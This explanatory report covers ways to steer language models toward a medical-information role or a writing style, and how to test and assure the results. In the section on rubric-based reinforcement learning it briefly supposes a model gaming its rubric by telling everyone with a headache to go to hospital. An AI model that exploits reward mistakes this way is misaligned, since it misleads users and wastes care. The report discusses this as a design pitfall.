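# Steering language models to a domain or a style, and testing that it works

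## What steering and assurance mean

Steering a language model means using a deliberate method to give its output a chosen property. The output may need to meet the standards of a particular subject, or follow a style, such as plain words or a warm tone. Companies that build general-purpose models do some steering before release, and developers who build products on those models do more. Assurance is the testing, evidence and argument that justify confidence that the resulting system is fit for a stated use.

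This report uses two examples throughout. In the first, a developer turns a general model into an assistant that gives medical information to the public, and wants it to be accurate and to correctly advise people when to see a doctor. In the second, a developer wants the same general model to write short stories without clichés.

### How a language model writes

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given the text "So long and thanks for", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This process generates both stories and answers to medical questions.

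To predict the next token, the model turns each token in the text so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, 12 to 96 or more according to Jurafsky and Martin (2025). Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the numbers for "it" draw on those for both "chicken" and "road", since "it" could refer to either. The lists that each layer computes are the model's activations, and they exist only while the model runs. Training sets a separate group of numbers, the weights, which stay fixed afterwards. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights.

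The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns each logit into a probability by raising *e* to the power of that logit and dividing the result by the sum of these results for all the logits. The table shows a worked example from Jurafsky and Martin with a vocabulary cut down to four words. The last column shows the probabilities recalculated without the word "all".

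| Next token | Logit | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability with "all" banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The program usually samples, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, because always taking the most probable token tends to produce generic and repetitive text. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before softmax. A value below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and a value above 1 spreads it more evenly. With sampling, the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next, so a tester learns little from asking it once.

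### Four places to intervene

A developer can change the output at four points in this picture. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM software library for building and comparing steering methods, and sorts the methods by these points.

Changing the input takes the least effort. A developer can place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's text. The one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long, and Jurafsky and Martin quote lines from it on chemical weapons and on the length of bullet points, so one document covers both subject matter and style. Instructions change the context, and through it the activations, but not the weights.

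A developer can also change the weights by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples or preferences. The medical developer might train the model on several thousand good answers to patients' questions. The change applies to every later conversation, whatever the prompt.

A more recent method changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, while it runs. A program adds a steering vector, such as a direction that researchers have found to go with formal writing, to the activations at some layer. The effect ends when the program stops adding the vector.

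The last place to steer a model is the choice of the next token, where a program can alter the probabilities or reject a token and draw again. The final column of the table shows the bluntest version, a ban on "all". Its probability goes to the other words in proportion to their existing probabilities, so "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.59. A fiction developer who bans the most common cliché this way gets the next most likely wording, which may well be the second most common cliché.

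Not every developer has access to all four. Some companies publish a model's weights, so anyone with the hardware can run the model and change its internals. Others keep the weights private and offer access only through an app or a programming interface, which limits outside developers to the prompt and any other controls the company provides. Research on activations outside the large companies therefore relies on open-weight models, often small ones, and its results may not apply to the strongest systems. Developers also combine methods, such as fine-tuning followed by a system prompt, and Miehling and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell which step produced which change.

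### Domain steering and style constraints

Domain steering is steering a model toward a subject and its standards. For the medical assistant, these include correct facts and correct advice about which symptoms can wait, which need a doctor this week, and which need an ambulance. A style constraint is a requirement on how a text is written, such as the fiction developer's ban on clichés. A product can need both, and they can conflict. The medical assistant should also use plain words, but simplifying a sentence may remove the qualification that made it true.

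The two kinds of target differ most in how failures are found. Many clichés are fixed phrases, so a search finds every instance in ten thousand stories within seconds. Searching does not settle everything, because a hackneyed plot is harder to search for and a worn phrase may suit a dull character, but a reader will wince at a cliché that is missed.

A missed emergency has no fixed wording. The assistant's answer may be polite, fluent and accurate in each sentence, and still recommend an antacid to someone having a heart attack. A clinician has to read the whole exchange to spot the mistake. Missed emergencies are also rare. If one conversation in 200 involves an emergency and the assistant misses one emergency in ten, a clinician who reads 1,000 random conversations will, more often than not, find no missed emergencies. A million conversations would include about 500, and some of the people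 whose emergencies were missed could die.

### What a test has to measure

A test of steering has to establish whether the target property appears, what else changed, and whether both findings hold for users and inputs the developer did not try. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much developers can miss if they measure only the target for the convenience of a single number.

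Chang and colleagues asked models to rewrite texts and scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. These scores place a text at a point in space, and a request is an arrow from that point to where the user wants the text to be. In an invented example with two of the scales, a text starts at 0.3 for both difficulty and formality, and the user asks only for a difficulty of 0.7. The model returns a text at 0.6 for both. Difficulty rose by 0.3 instead of the requested 0.4, a shortfall of 25 per cent, which they call miscalibration. Formality also rose by 0.3, which is a side effect, a change in the output that the steering was not meant to cause. Dividing this unrequested change by the total distance the text moved, about 0.42, gives 0.71.

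Real models did about as badly as the invented one. When asked to make text harder to read, with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 70B also made it more formal. On the main test, which used all four scales, its median score for sideways movement was 0.718, the best in the Llama family. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are old. But the larger and newer models among them got closer to the requested amount of change while still moving sideways nearly as much as the others. This is some reason to doubt that general progress alone removes side effects.

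Measuring only side effects would also be misleading, because an output that just copies the source text has none but is useless. In one experiment, a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, copied the source text in 135 of 1,024 cases.

Most steering methods have a strength setting, and changing it changes both the target behavior and the side effects. Miehling and colleagues steered a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, by making it weight the instructions in its prompt more heavily, at strengths from 5 to 30. The model followed instructions best at around 10 to 15. At higher strengths it followed them less well, and the quality of its answers, which had already dropped, fell further. A result at one strength is therefore weak evidence of how the method performs at another.

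Developers cannot measure everything that steering might change, so it helps to predict which behaviours will shift. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering toward one behaviour affects others, using 67 behaviours and three open-weight models. Side effects were common and often lopsided, in that steering toward one behaviour could shift a second more than steering toward the second shifted the first. They were also largely predictable from the model's activations before any steering. This is encouraging for developers who steer through activations, but it does not show that the side effects of a prompt or of fine-tuning are as predictable.

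Steering can do more damage on new inputs even when its intended effect stays the same. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, built steering methods with English examples and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. One simple method adds the average difference between activations with and without a concept. On the small model Gemma 2 2B, it raised the presence of the concept by 0.31 points on a two-point scale, both in English and on average in the other languages. But it also made answers less relevant to the user's request, by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages. A developer who checked only for the concept would have missed this larger loss. The medical assistant faces a similar risk even in one language, because its developer may test it on tidy case descriptions while its users type fragments and leave out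 an important symptom.

### Assurance

The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard *Systems and software engineering* (2025) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". It defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that a defined property stays within stated limits, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Test results are evidence, and an argument has to connect them to the claim.

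A claim about the medical assistant might be that, when adults describe symptoms in English, this version advises emergency care in at least 99 per cent of the cases where a panel of clinicians would. A benchmark score is much weaker than such a claim because it is an average over one fixed set of questions, and averages can hide failures in the cases that matter most. An assistant that missed all 20 emergencies in a test of 1,000 questions but got everything else right would score 98 per cent.

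Even a test made up only of emergencies has to be large. If the assistant handles 100 of them without a miss, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. Supporting the 99 per cent claim at the usual level of statistical confidence takes about 300 emergencies with no misses, and those 300 must resemble the ones that users will bring. That resemblance has to be justified in the assurance argument, because a test score can't establish it. The claim also stops applying when the developer changes the model or its prompt. The standard's vocabulary doesn't cover services in continuous operation, such as most chatbots, so records from use have to fill part of that gap.

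How much assurance a developer needs depends on how much harm a failure could do. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) advises that a smaller range of techniques can be enough for low-risk uses, but that high-risk uses need a more robust combination. For the story writer, a phrase count and a few dozen readers may be enough. The medical assistant needs most of the kinds of evidence described below, along with an assurance case, which is a documented argument that the evidence supports the claim.

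### Kinds of evidence

The kinds of evidence differ in cost and in how close they come to people using a system for their own purposes.

| Evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark comparisons | Which steering method does best on the same inputs? | Whether those inputs resemble the intended use |
| Counts of phrases | How often does a listed word or construction appear, compared with human writing? | Whether the text is any good |
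| Readers' judgements | Do people notice the change, and do they like it? | Whether the content is correct |
| Experiments on side effects | What else shifts when the tone or subject changes? | Changes that nobody thought to measure |
| Expert-graded medical tests | Is the answer to a written case correct, and urgent enough? | Whether a worried person would give the same details or follow the advice |
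| Randomised studies with users | Do people decide better with the assistant than without it? | Rare harms, which few participants will meet |
| Records from systems in use | What goes wrong among actual users? | Failures that nobody reports, and what would have happened without the system |

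## Steering by instructions, reference documents and further training

A developer can steer a model by giving it instructions, supplying documents for it to answer from, or training it further. The developer can change instructions and documents in minutes, while training takes more work.

### Instructions

A system prompt usually sets a chatbot's role, subject, tone and limits. *Creating customized chatbots with ChatGPT to promote physical activity* gives a sample prompt for adults with type 2 diabetes that tells the chatbot to act as an exercise coach, encourage gradual progress and avoid making diagnoses. Such instructions make a compliant answer more likely but do not guarantee one.

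A short system prompt for the medical assistant might consist of the four instructions in this table.

| Instruction | What a program can check |
|---|---|
| "Give general health information to adults in the UK. Do not diagnose, and do not tell anyone to change a prescribed medicine." | Very little. A search for "you have" finds some diagnoses and many harmless sentences. |
| "Use everyday words, and sentences of no more than 20 words. Explain any medical term." | Sentence length, and whether terms from a list appear, but not whether the explanation is clear. |
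| "If the user may have sudden chest pain, trouble breathing, weakness on one side or heavy bleeding, begin with 'Call 999 now.'" | Whether the answer begins with those words, but not whether it should have. |
| "If your advice depends on something the user has not mentioned, such as their age or medicines, ask about it first. Never delay emergency advice to ask a question." | Whether the answer contains a question, but not whether it is the right one. |

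Programs are best at checking the style clauses. The clauses that protect people need to be checked by a clinician or a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output. The emergency clause is also hard to write completely. Someone having a heart attack may type that an elephant is sitting on them, and no list of symptoms will cover every such phrase, so the developer has to rely on the model's general knowledge.

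Developers often add worked examples, such as three patients' questions with good answers. The model tends to continue the pattern, so examples can convey things that are hard to put into a rule, like how much reassurance is too much. They can also convey things nobody intended, so if all three answers recommend seeing a pharmacist, the assistant may do so too often.

*Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes Medprompt, a method that picks new examples to suit each question. It also has the model write out its reasoning and answer several times, with the multiple-choice options in a different order each time, then combines the answers by vote. With Medprompt, a general model matched or beat medically fine-tuned ones on standard benchmarks. *OpenMedLM* reported in 2024 that prompting could beat fine-tuning for open-weight models too. Voting suits multiple-choice questions, but two free-text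 answers to a patient rarely match, so the medical assistant could use only part of the method.

A workflow splits the job into several calls to the model, so that each call carries fewer instructions. One call might look for signs of an emergency, another draft the answer and a third rewrite it in plain words. An ordinary program might then count the words. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark of long instructions, suggests splitting tasks this way because models almost never followed every instruction once the text ran past 6,000 words. But each step can add a mistake. The rewriting step may cut the sentence about when to call an ambulance, so the workflow needs a check after that step.

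### How well models keep to instructions

A model that follows each instruction most of the time may still rarely follow all of them at once. If it obeys each of seven rules in 90 per cent of answers, and the failures are independent, it obeys all seven in only 48 per cent (0.9⁷). In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) found that failures are nearly independent. The study gave 15 models between one and twelve rules at a time, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a ban on a letter, and used programs to check the answers. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, followed every rule less than half the time when given seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three rules or fewer. Asking the models to plan first made no difference. When they could correct their answers or make five attempts, they managed only one or two more rules.

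These rules are harder than most of what a developer would ask for, and the models followed even a single rule only 71 per cent of the time. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested many more rules, but easier ones, mostly words to include or avoid. Given ten rules, Claude Sonnet 5 satisfied all of them in 94 per cent of essays. That fell to 24 per cent with 40 rules and to zero with 80. No single layout, such as bullet points or plain text, worked best across the five models. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models and hurt two others, so a developer can't assume that advice about layout or placement carries over between models.

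How reliably a model follows rules depends on the kind of rule as well as the number of rules. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a much older model, avoided banned words 95 per cent of the time but wrote the requested number of sentences only 73 per cent of the time.

A model may not need to follow a style guide perfectly, since breaking one of 80 word bans does little harm. But the one rule the medical assistant breaks could be the rule about emergencies, so its developer has good reason to keep the prompt short and test that rule separately.

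Instructions also have to last through a conversation. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested seven models by giving them one standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then asking questions that invited longer answers. Over 12 turns, six of the models satisfied both the rule and the latest request at least 90 per cent of the time on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 62 per cent of the time. In 89 per cent of the failures examined, the model could state the rule correctly but had not followed it, so asking a model what its rules are is a poor test of whether it follows them.

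Models followed rules less accurately as conversations went on. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, most of them open-weight, in 50-turn conversations using rules from real users' requests. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy fell by an average of 26 per cent with a single rule, 38 per cent with three rules from the start, and 63 per cent when the user introduced the three one at a time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost no more than 12 per cent with one rule but 40 per cent when rules accumulated. When the user replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to about its starting level. This suggests that repeating an important rule late in a conversation could help.

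One suspected cause of persona drift, according to earlier work summarized in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the system prompt has less influence on the model's predictions as other text accumulates. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that over 100 turns, models instructed to be cold became warmer and sarcastic ones became less hostile, as they drifted back toward their defaults. Those defaults come from training, which is a reason to train the desired manner into a model instead of only asking for it in the prompt.

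### Prompts in health coaching chatbots

Developers have published little good evidence about the prompts they use in health. *Prompt design in large language model health coaching chatbots* (Incze, Khademioore and colleagues, 2026) found 12 peer-reviewed studies in a search up to October 2025. Seven tested prompts on simulated cases, three involved real people, and only one measured clinical outcomes. Nine did not report the temperature setting, which makes their results harder to reproduce. The paper also cites an earlier review of 137 studies of health advice from chatbots, 136 of which did not report how the researchers had developed their prompts.

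Most of the 12 studies tested more specific prompts. One team asked GPT-4o for a 12-week exercise plan for people with type 2 diabetes, then added clinical guidelines and an instruction to consider reasons for avoiding exercise. The plans followed the guidelines somewhat better, but still had safety gaps for patients with other illnesses.

Another of the studies found that changing a prompt can improve results on one measure and worsen them on another. The researchers asked GPT-4 and Llama 3 to write instructions for taking medicines in 104 outpatient cases. Compared with a basic prompt, a detailed one that also asked for unbiased language raised the share of fully adequate instructions from 6.7 to 17.3 per cent, but it also raised the share that could lead a patient to take the medicine incorrectly from 24.0 to 31.7 per cent.

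Giving the model a professional role often improved its answers, though in nutrition, questions written in a patient's style got better answers. When researchers deliberately asked the model to act as an unconventional wellness coach with extreme ideas, it suggested skydiving for a person with depression.

The study with clinical outcomes was a randomised trial of mental health chatbots with 202 participants. People who used versions with elaborate prompts reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness afterwards, while those who used the model without such a prompt showed no significant change. Only the improvement in anxiety lasted a week. The versions also differed in other ways, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the prompts.

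### Reference documents

A model's medical knowledge may be outdated or incomplete, and instructions can't supply what is missing. Retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation, adds relevant passages to the prompt each time a user asks something. The medical developer collects approved leaflets and guidelines and cuts them into short passages. When a question arrives, a search program scores every passage and puts the best few in the prompt, with instructions to answer from them and cite them. The developer can update the advice by replacing a leaflet.

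The search program can score passages by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to rare words. It can also compare meanings. A separate model turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers called embeddings, and the program picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The query "can't catch my breath" shares no useful word with a passage about dyspnoea, the medical term for breathlessness, but their embeddings may be close. Word matching works better when the question contains the exact name of an unusual drug, and some systems combine both scores.

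In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models*, Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 clinical studies and found that retrieval helped most when the documents were authoritative and closely matched the questions. Access to one European guideline on heart attacks and related conditions raised ChatGPT-4o's accuracy on guideline questions from 71.1 to 92.1 per cent. But on 2,000 hospital cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better without retrieval. A small Llama model also did worse with retrieval until researchers split the documents at their section headings and combined word matching with embeddings. The effect sizes are uncertain because Patel and colleagues judged 25 of the 35 studies to be at high risk of bias.

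The review by Incze and colleagues is closer to the medical assistant's case. In 83 prescription cases, adding the official patient leaflets to the prompt cut the share of instructions that could lead to incorrect use from 37.3 to 16.9 per cent. That is a large improvement, but about one in six instructions could still lead to incorrect use. The model tested was small and is now old.

Some models can process hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, so a developer could skip the search and paste in every leaflet. Eliav tested this approach with an invented encyclopedia. Five models answered nearly every factual question correctly with up to about 64,000 tokens of text. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku got 38 per cent right from plain text and more than 80 per cent from the same facts in other layouts. None of the models made up an answer when the text lacked the fact, but with longer texts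 they more often refused questions whose answers were there.

An assistant can misreport its source even when the search finds the right passage. Suppose a leaflet says that adults can take a medicine for three days unless they have kidney disease. The assistant may drop the exception to keep the sentence short, or apply the advice to a child. It may also cite the leaflet for a dose that the model learned in training and the leaflet never mentions. A program can confirm that the leaflet exists and that any quoted words appear in it, but a person or a model judge has to check whether the leaflet supports the answer.

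### Further training

Instructions and reference documents are cheap, a clinician can read them, and the developer can withdraw a bad one the same day. But they take up space in every prompt, and some qualities are hard to describe. A fiction developer may recognise good dialogue at once and still be unable to write a rule for it. Training can teach such a quality from examples, and the prompt then doesn't need to describe it. However, nobody can read the change in the weights, correcting one fault may take another round of training, and training can damage abilities the model already had.

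**Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to imitate example answers. It adjusts the weights to raise the probability that the model assigns to each token of an example. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of this probability. The loss falls from 1.61 to 0.69 when the probability of the right token rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The model learns to copy whatever is in the examples, so if doctors wrote curt answers, it will learn to be curt.

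Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of hardware. **Low-rank adaptation**, or LoRA, leaves the existing weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A layer keeps its weights in grids of numbers called matrices, and LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W + BA

where B and A are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, 0.4 per cent as many as W. Training usually starts with B at zero, so that the model at first behaves as before, and then changes only B and A. The developer can later remove the addition or swap in another.

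LoRA's low rank restricts how the weights can change, so it should suit a tone or a narrow task better than a large body of new facts. Consistent with this, Patel and colleagues report in their review that fine-tuning, usually with LoRA or a memory-saving version of it, worked best on narrow tasks with labelled examples, and that a few hundred good examples were often enough.

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model good answers but not what is wrong with bad ones. **Direct preference optimisation**, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one that people prefer and one that they reject. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* includes Med42 v2-70B, a medical model trained with DPO. To teach plain language, a pair might consist of two answers to a user whose stomach hurts after taking ibuprofen for a bad back.

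| Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|
| "Stop taking the ibuprofen and ask a pharmacist about a different painkiller. If you vomit blood or your poo is black and sticky, call 999, because your stomach may be bleeding." | "Discontinue the NSAID and consult a pharmacist regarding alternative analgesia. If haematemesis or melaena occurs, call 999, as this may indicate gastrointestinal haemorrhage." |

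Both answers give the same advice, so training on the pair mainly teaches the model to use plain wording. If the preferred answer left out the warning about bleeding, the model would also learn to leave out warnings.

For each pair, DPO computes this loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(p) / π₀(p) ) − log( π(r) / π₀(r) ) ] )

Here *p* is the preferred answer and *r* is the rejected one. π(*p*) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole preferred answer, given the question, and π₀(*p*) is the probability that a frozen copy of the model, made before this training, assigns to it. π(*r*) and π₀(*r*) are the same probabilities for the rejected answer. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. β is a setting, and higher values keep the model closer to the frozen copy. Logarithms are natural.

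Before training, the model and its copy assign the same probability to each answer, so the square bracket is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log probability of the plain answer from −62 to −58 and lowers that of the technical answer from −50 to −56. The bracket becomes 4 − (−6) = 10. With β at 0.1, σ(0.1 × 10) is 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. If the plain answer instead fell to −64 and the technical one to −62, the bracket would be −2 − (−12), which is also 10. The loss would be just as low, even though the model would have become less likely to write the plain answer. A developer therefore can't rely on the loss and has to test what the trained model writes.

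**Reinforcement learning against a rubric** trains a model on its own answers, which are scored against a list of criteria, each worth points. For a question about a child with a fever and a stiff neck, the rubric might give five points for sending the family to emergency care and two for using plain words. The model writes four answers, and a judge model scores them 7, 5, 2 and 2. Training then makes the two answers that scored above the average of 4 more likely and the other two less likely.

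Training with a rubric doesn't require anyone to write a model answer, which helps when good answers can take many forms. But the model learns to earn whatever points the rubric gives, including any given by mistake. If the rubric rewards advice to seek emergency care and never penalises needless advice, the assistant may learn to tell everyone with a headache to go to hospital. In *Medmarks*, a set of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) relied less on a model judge in a small demonstration of reinforcement learning. Programs checked the answers to medical calculations and multiple-choice questions, and the judge scored only the diagnostic cases.

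### Medical models and general models

Whether medical training helps depends on which model the trained one is compared with. A medically trained model usually beats the model it was built from. *Tug of Watts* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-14B on medical questions from 74.7 to 81.0 per cent. Warner and colleagues compared six medical models with general ones on benchmarks with checkable answers. The table gives four of these comparisons as win rates, which measure how often a model beats the others across the benchmarks.

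| Medical model | Win rate | Starting model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 0.378 | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.502 | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 0.552 | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.500 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 0.598 | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 |

Part of Baichuan-M2's lead may come from its training to reason before answering, which its starting model lacked. Baichuan-M3 fell slightly behind on these questions but scored higher on open-ended ones, 0.568 to 0.516, where language models judged the answers.

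Medical training can also make a model worse in some ways. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medically fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B handled medical jargon worse than the general version and was more overconfident. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) found that further training on German medical text greatly improved a model with 7 billion weights on German medical benchmarks, but the training also introduced wordiness and a tendency to mix languages.

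The best general models have mostly stayed ahead of medical models. On the checkable questions in *Medmarks*, Gemini 3 Pro had a win rate of 0.663, against 0.598 for the best medical model. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that two medical models scored 17 and 20 per cent higher than their starting models, but Qwen3-8B, a small general model, had the highest average of all the models tested. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma scored 78.5 per cent overall, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2 per cent, but it was weaker on open-ended tasks such as writing a management plan, which are closer to what a medical assistant does.

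*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* points out that these results do not prove medical training is useless, because the models also differ in generation, scale and general ability. A fair test would give the strongest general models the same medical training, but outside researchers can't freely retrain models whose weights are private.

A related dispute is about finished products for doctors. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* that general models beat specialised clinical assistants. The version in *Nature Medicine* compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer of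 the first draft wrote that the study's design had "fundamental flaws", but allowed that the basic observation might be right. The journalist Simon Spichak calls the study contested and notes a lack of independent evaluations.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) reached the opposite ranking. Experts rated OpenEvidence above GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on accuracy, quality of sources and other scales. Both rankings could be right, because good sources help a doctor check an answer but an exam-style benchmark doesn't score them. Both studies compare whole products, which may differ in their retrieval and instructions as well as their training, so they provide little evidence about the effect of fine-tuning.

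Small medical models are still attractive where cost or privacy is the deciding factor. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports a 500-fold difference in computing cost between MedGemma 4B and the most expensive model in its comparison, and only minor losses on general benchmarks from the medical training. A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company can run such a model on its own computers, but it would still need to test the model on its own patients. In the review by Patel and colleagues, one LoRA-based system for recognising strokes was right in 99.0 per cent of cases in its developers' own data, but in only 79.1 per cent of cases in patients from elsewhere.

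## Steering by changing a model's activations or word probabilities

A developer who runs a model on their own computers can also steer it while it writes by changing its activations or the probabilities of the next token.

### How activation steering works

Some properties of a text correspond roughly to directions in a model's activations, so moving the activations along one of them gives the output more of that property. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives truthfulness, sentiment and refusal of requests as examples.

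To find a direction for plain wording, the medical developer could collect a few hundred pairs of answers that give the same advice, once in plain words and once in technical ones. A program runs every answer through the model and records the activations at one layer. It averages the activations for each set, then subtracts the technical average from the plain one to get the steering vector, v. The subtraction cancels what the two sets have in common but keeps every difference between them, so if the plain answers are also shorter or mention fewer side effects, the vector will push the model toward those traits too.

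While the model writes, the program replaces each activation h at that layer with

h' = h + αv

where α is the strength. A negative α pushes toward technical wording.

This example uses activations with two numbers, though real ones contain thousands. Suppose the activations average (0, 3) for the plain answers and (2, 1) for the technical ones. Subtracting the technical average from the plain one gives v = (−2, 2). The model has written "Pain that spreads to your arm may mean a", and its activation is h = (1, 2). With α = 0.5, the steered activation is h' = h + αv = (1, 2) + (−1, 1) = (0, 3).

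For simplicity, suppose this is the last layer and each medical term is a single token. The model computes a term's logit by multiplying each of the activation's two numbers by the term's corresponding output weight and adding the results. "Heart attack" has output weights (0, 1), so steering raises its logit from 2 to 3. "Myocardial infarction" has weights (1, 0.5), so steering lowers its logit from 2 to 1.5. If these are the only two candidates, the chance of "heart attack" rises from 50 to about 82 per cent. The developer did not have to list "heart attack" as a preferred term, and the same vector should favour plain words for other conditions.

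### Why too much strength damages the text

A third candidate, "tummy", has output weights (−3, −1). It makes no sense in this sentence, and without steering it has almost no chance of appearing.

| Strength α | Steered activation | "heart attack" | "myocardial infarction" | "tummy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 50% | 50% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | (0, 3) | 82% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 2 | (−3, 6) | 95% | 0.2% | 5% |
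| 5 | (−9, 12) | 5% | under 0.1% | 95% |

At a strength of 5, the activation is far from any the model produces on ordinary text, plain or technical. "Tummy" gets the highest probability because it lies furthest along the direction of plain wording, whether or not it fits the sentence.

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that, in a simplified language model, most words related to the target become more likely as the steering strength α grows, reach a peak and then fade, while a few extreme words keep rising. They saw the same pattern in experiments with real models. They also proved that, when α is near zero, the loss on ordinary text grows with the square of α, so a small strength raises the loss only slightly, and doubling it roughly quadruples the increase.

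At very high strengths, the prompt stops affecting the model's predictions. Models rescale their activations to a standard size before using them, which leaves only the direction. With α at 100, the activation (1, 2) becomes (−199, 202), and a different one, (3, −1), becomes (−197, 199). Rescaled to a length of 1, both are (−0.70, 0.71), so the model would predict the same next word for both. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a medical vector at a strength of 200, the most likely next words included "cardiovascular" and "neurological".

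Strong steering can damage a model's output. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that repetition rises sharply once the steering strength passes a certain point. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering toward compassion with one method lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strength, though steering toward honesty left their length stable.

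Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that developers first find the steering strength at which the text visibly breaks down. They then pick the lower strength that has the strongest effect while keeping the loss of quality within a limit set in advance.

### From one pair of prompts to large collections

The simplest version of the method needs only two prompts. In *Activation Addition* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference while a model continued "I hate you because". The model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" instead of the insult it produced without steering. They also made a vector from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt, and generated 200 continuations of a sentence about meeting a friend. When they added the vector at the best layer, more than 90 per cent of the continuations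 mentioned something related to weddings, compared with about 2 per cent without steering.

Two prompts differ in unintended ways as well as the intended one, and averaging over many texts reduces the effect of the unintended differences. Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues used thousands of restaurant reviews, online comments and lines of Shakespeare in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (2024). To make the vector for each style, they took its average activations and subtracted the average for all the other styles, so they didn't need to know which style the model would otherwise have used. They added the vectors at layers 18 to 20 of Alpaca-7B, a small model.

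They also tried finding each vector by adjusting it until it made the model produce a chosen sentence. This took 100 to 150 hours of computing per collection of texts, while recording activations took at most eight hours and produced vectors with a stronger effect on sentiment.

Vectors for positive or negative sentiment changed the answers to 49 subjective prompts, such as a request to describe a piece of artwork, but made no notable difference to the answers to 50 factual ones. That is reassuring if the aim is to change the style without changing the facts. It also suggests that a vector for warmth may do little when the medical assistant gives a short factual answer, which might be when a worried user most wants warmth.

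### Adjusting the strength as the model writes

A fixed α adds the same shift to every token's activation, even though some activations are already close to the target and others are far from it. A partial remedy is to shrink the steered activation back to its original length, as Leino and Karlgren did in *Controlling Language and Style of Multi-lingual Generative Language Models with Control Vectors*. This corrects the activation's length but not its direction. In the example above, at a strength of 5, shrinking the activation would reduce the chance of "tummy" from 95 to 59 per cent.

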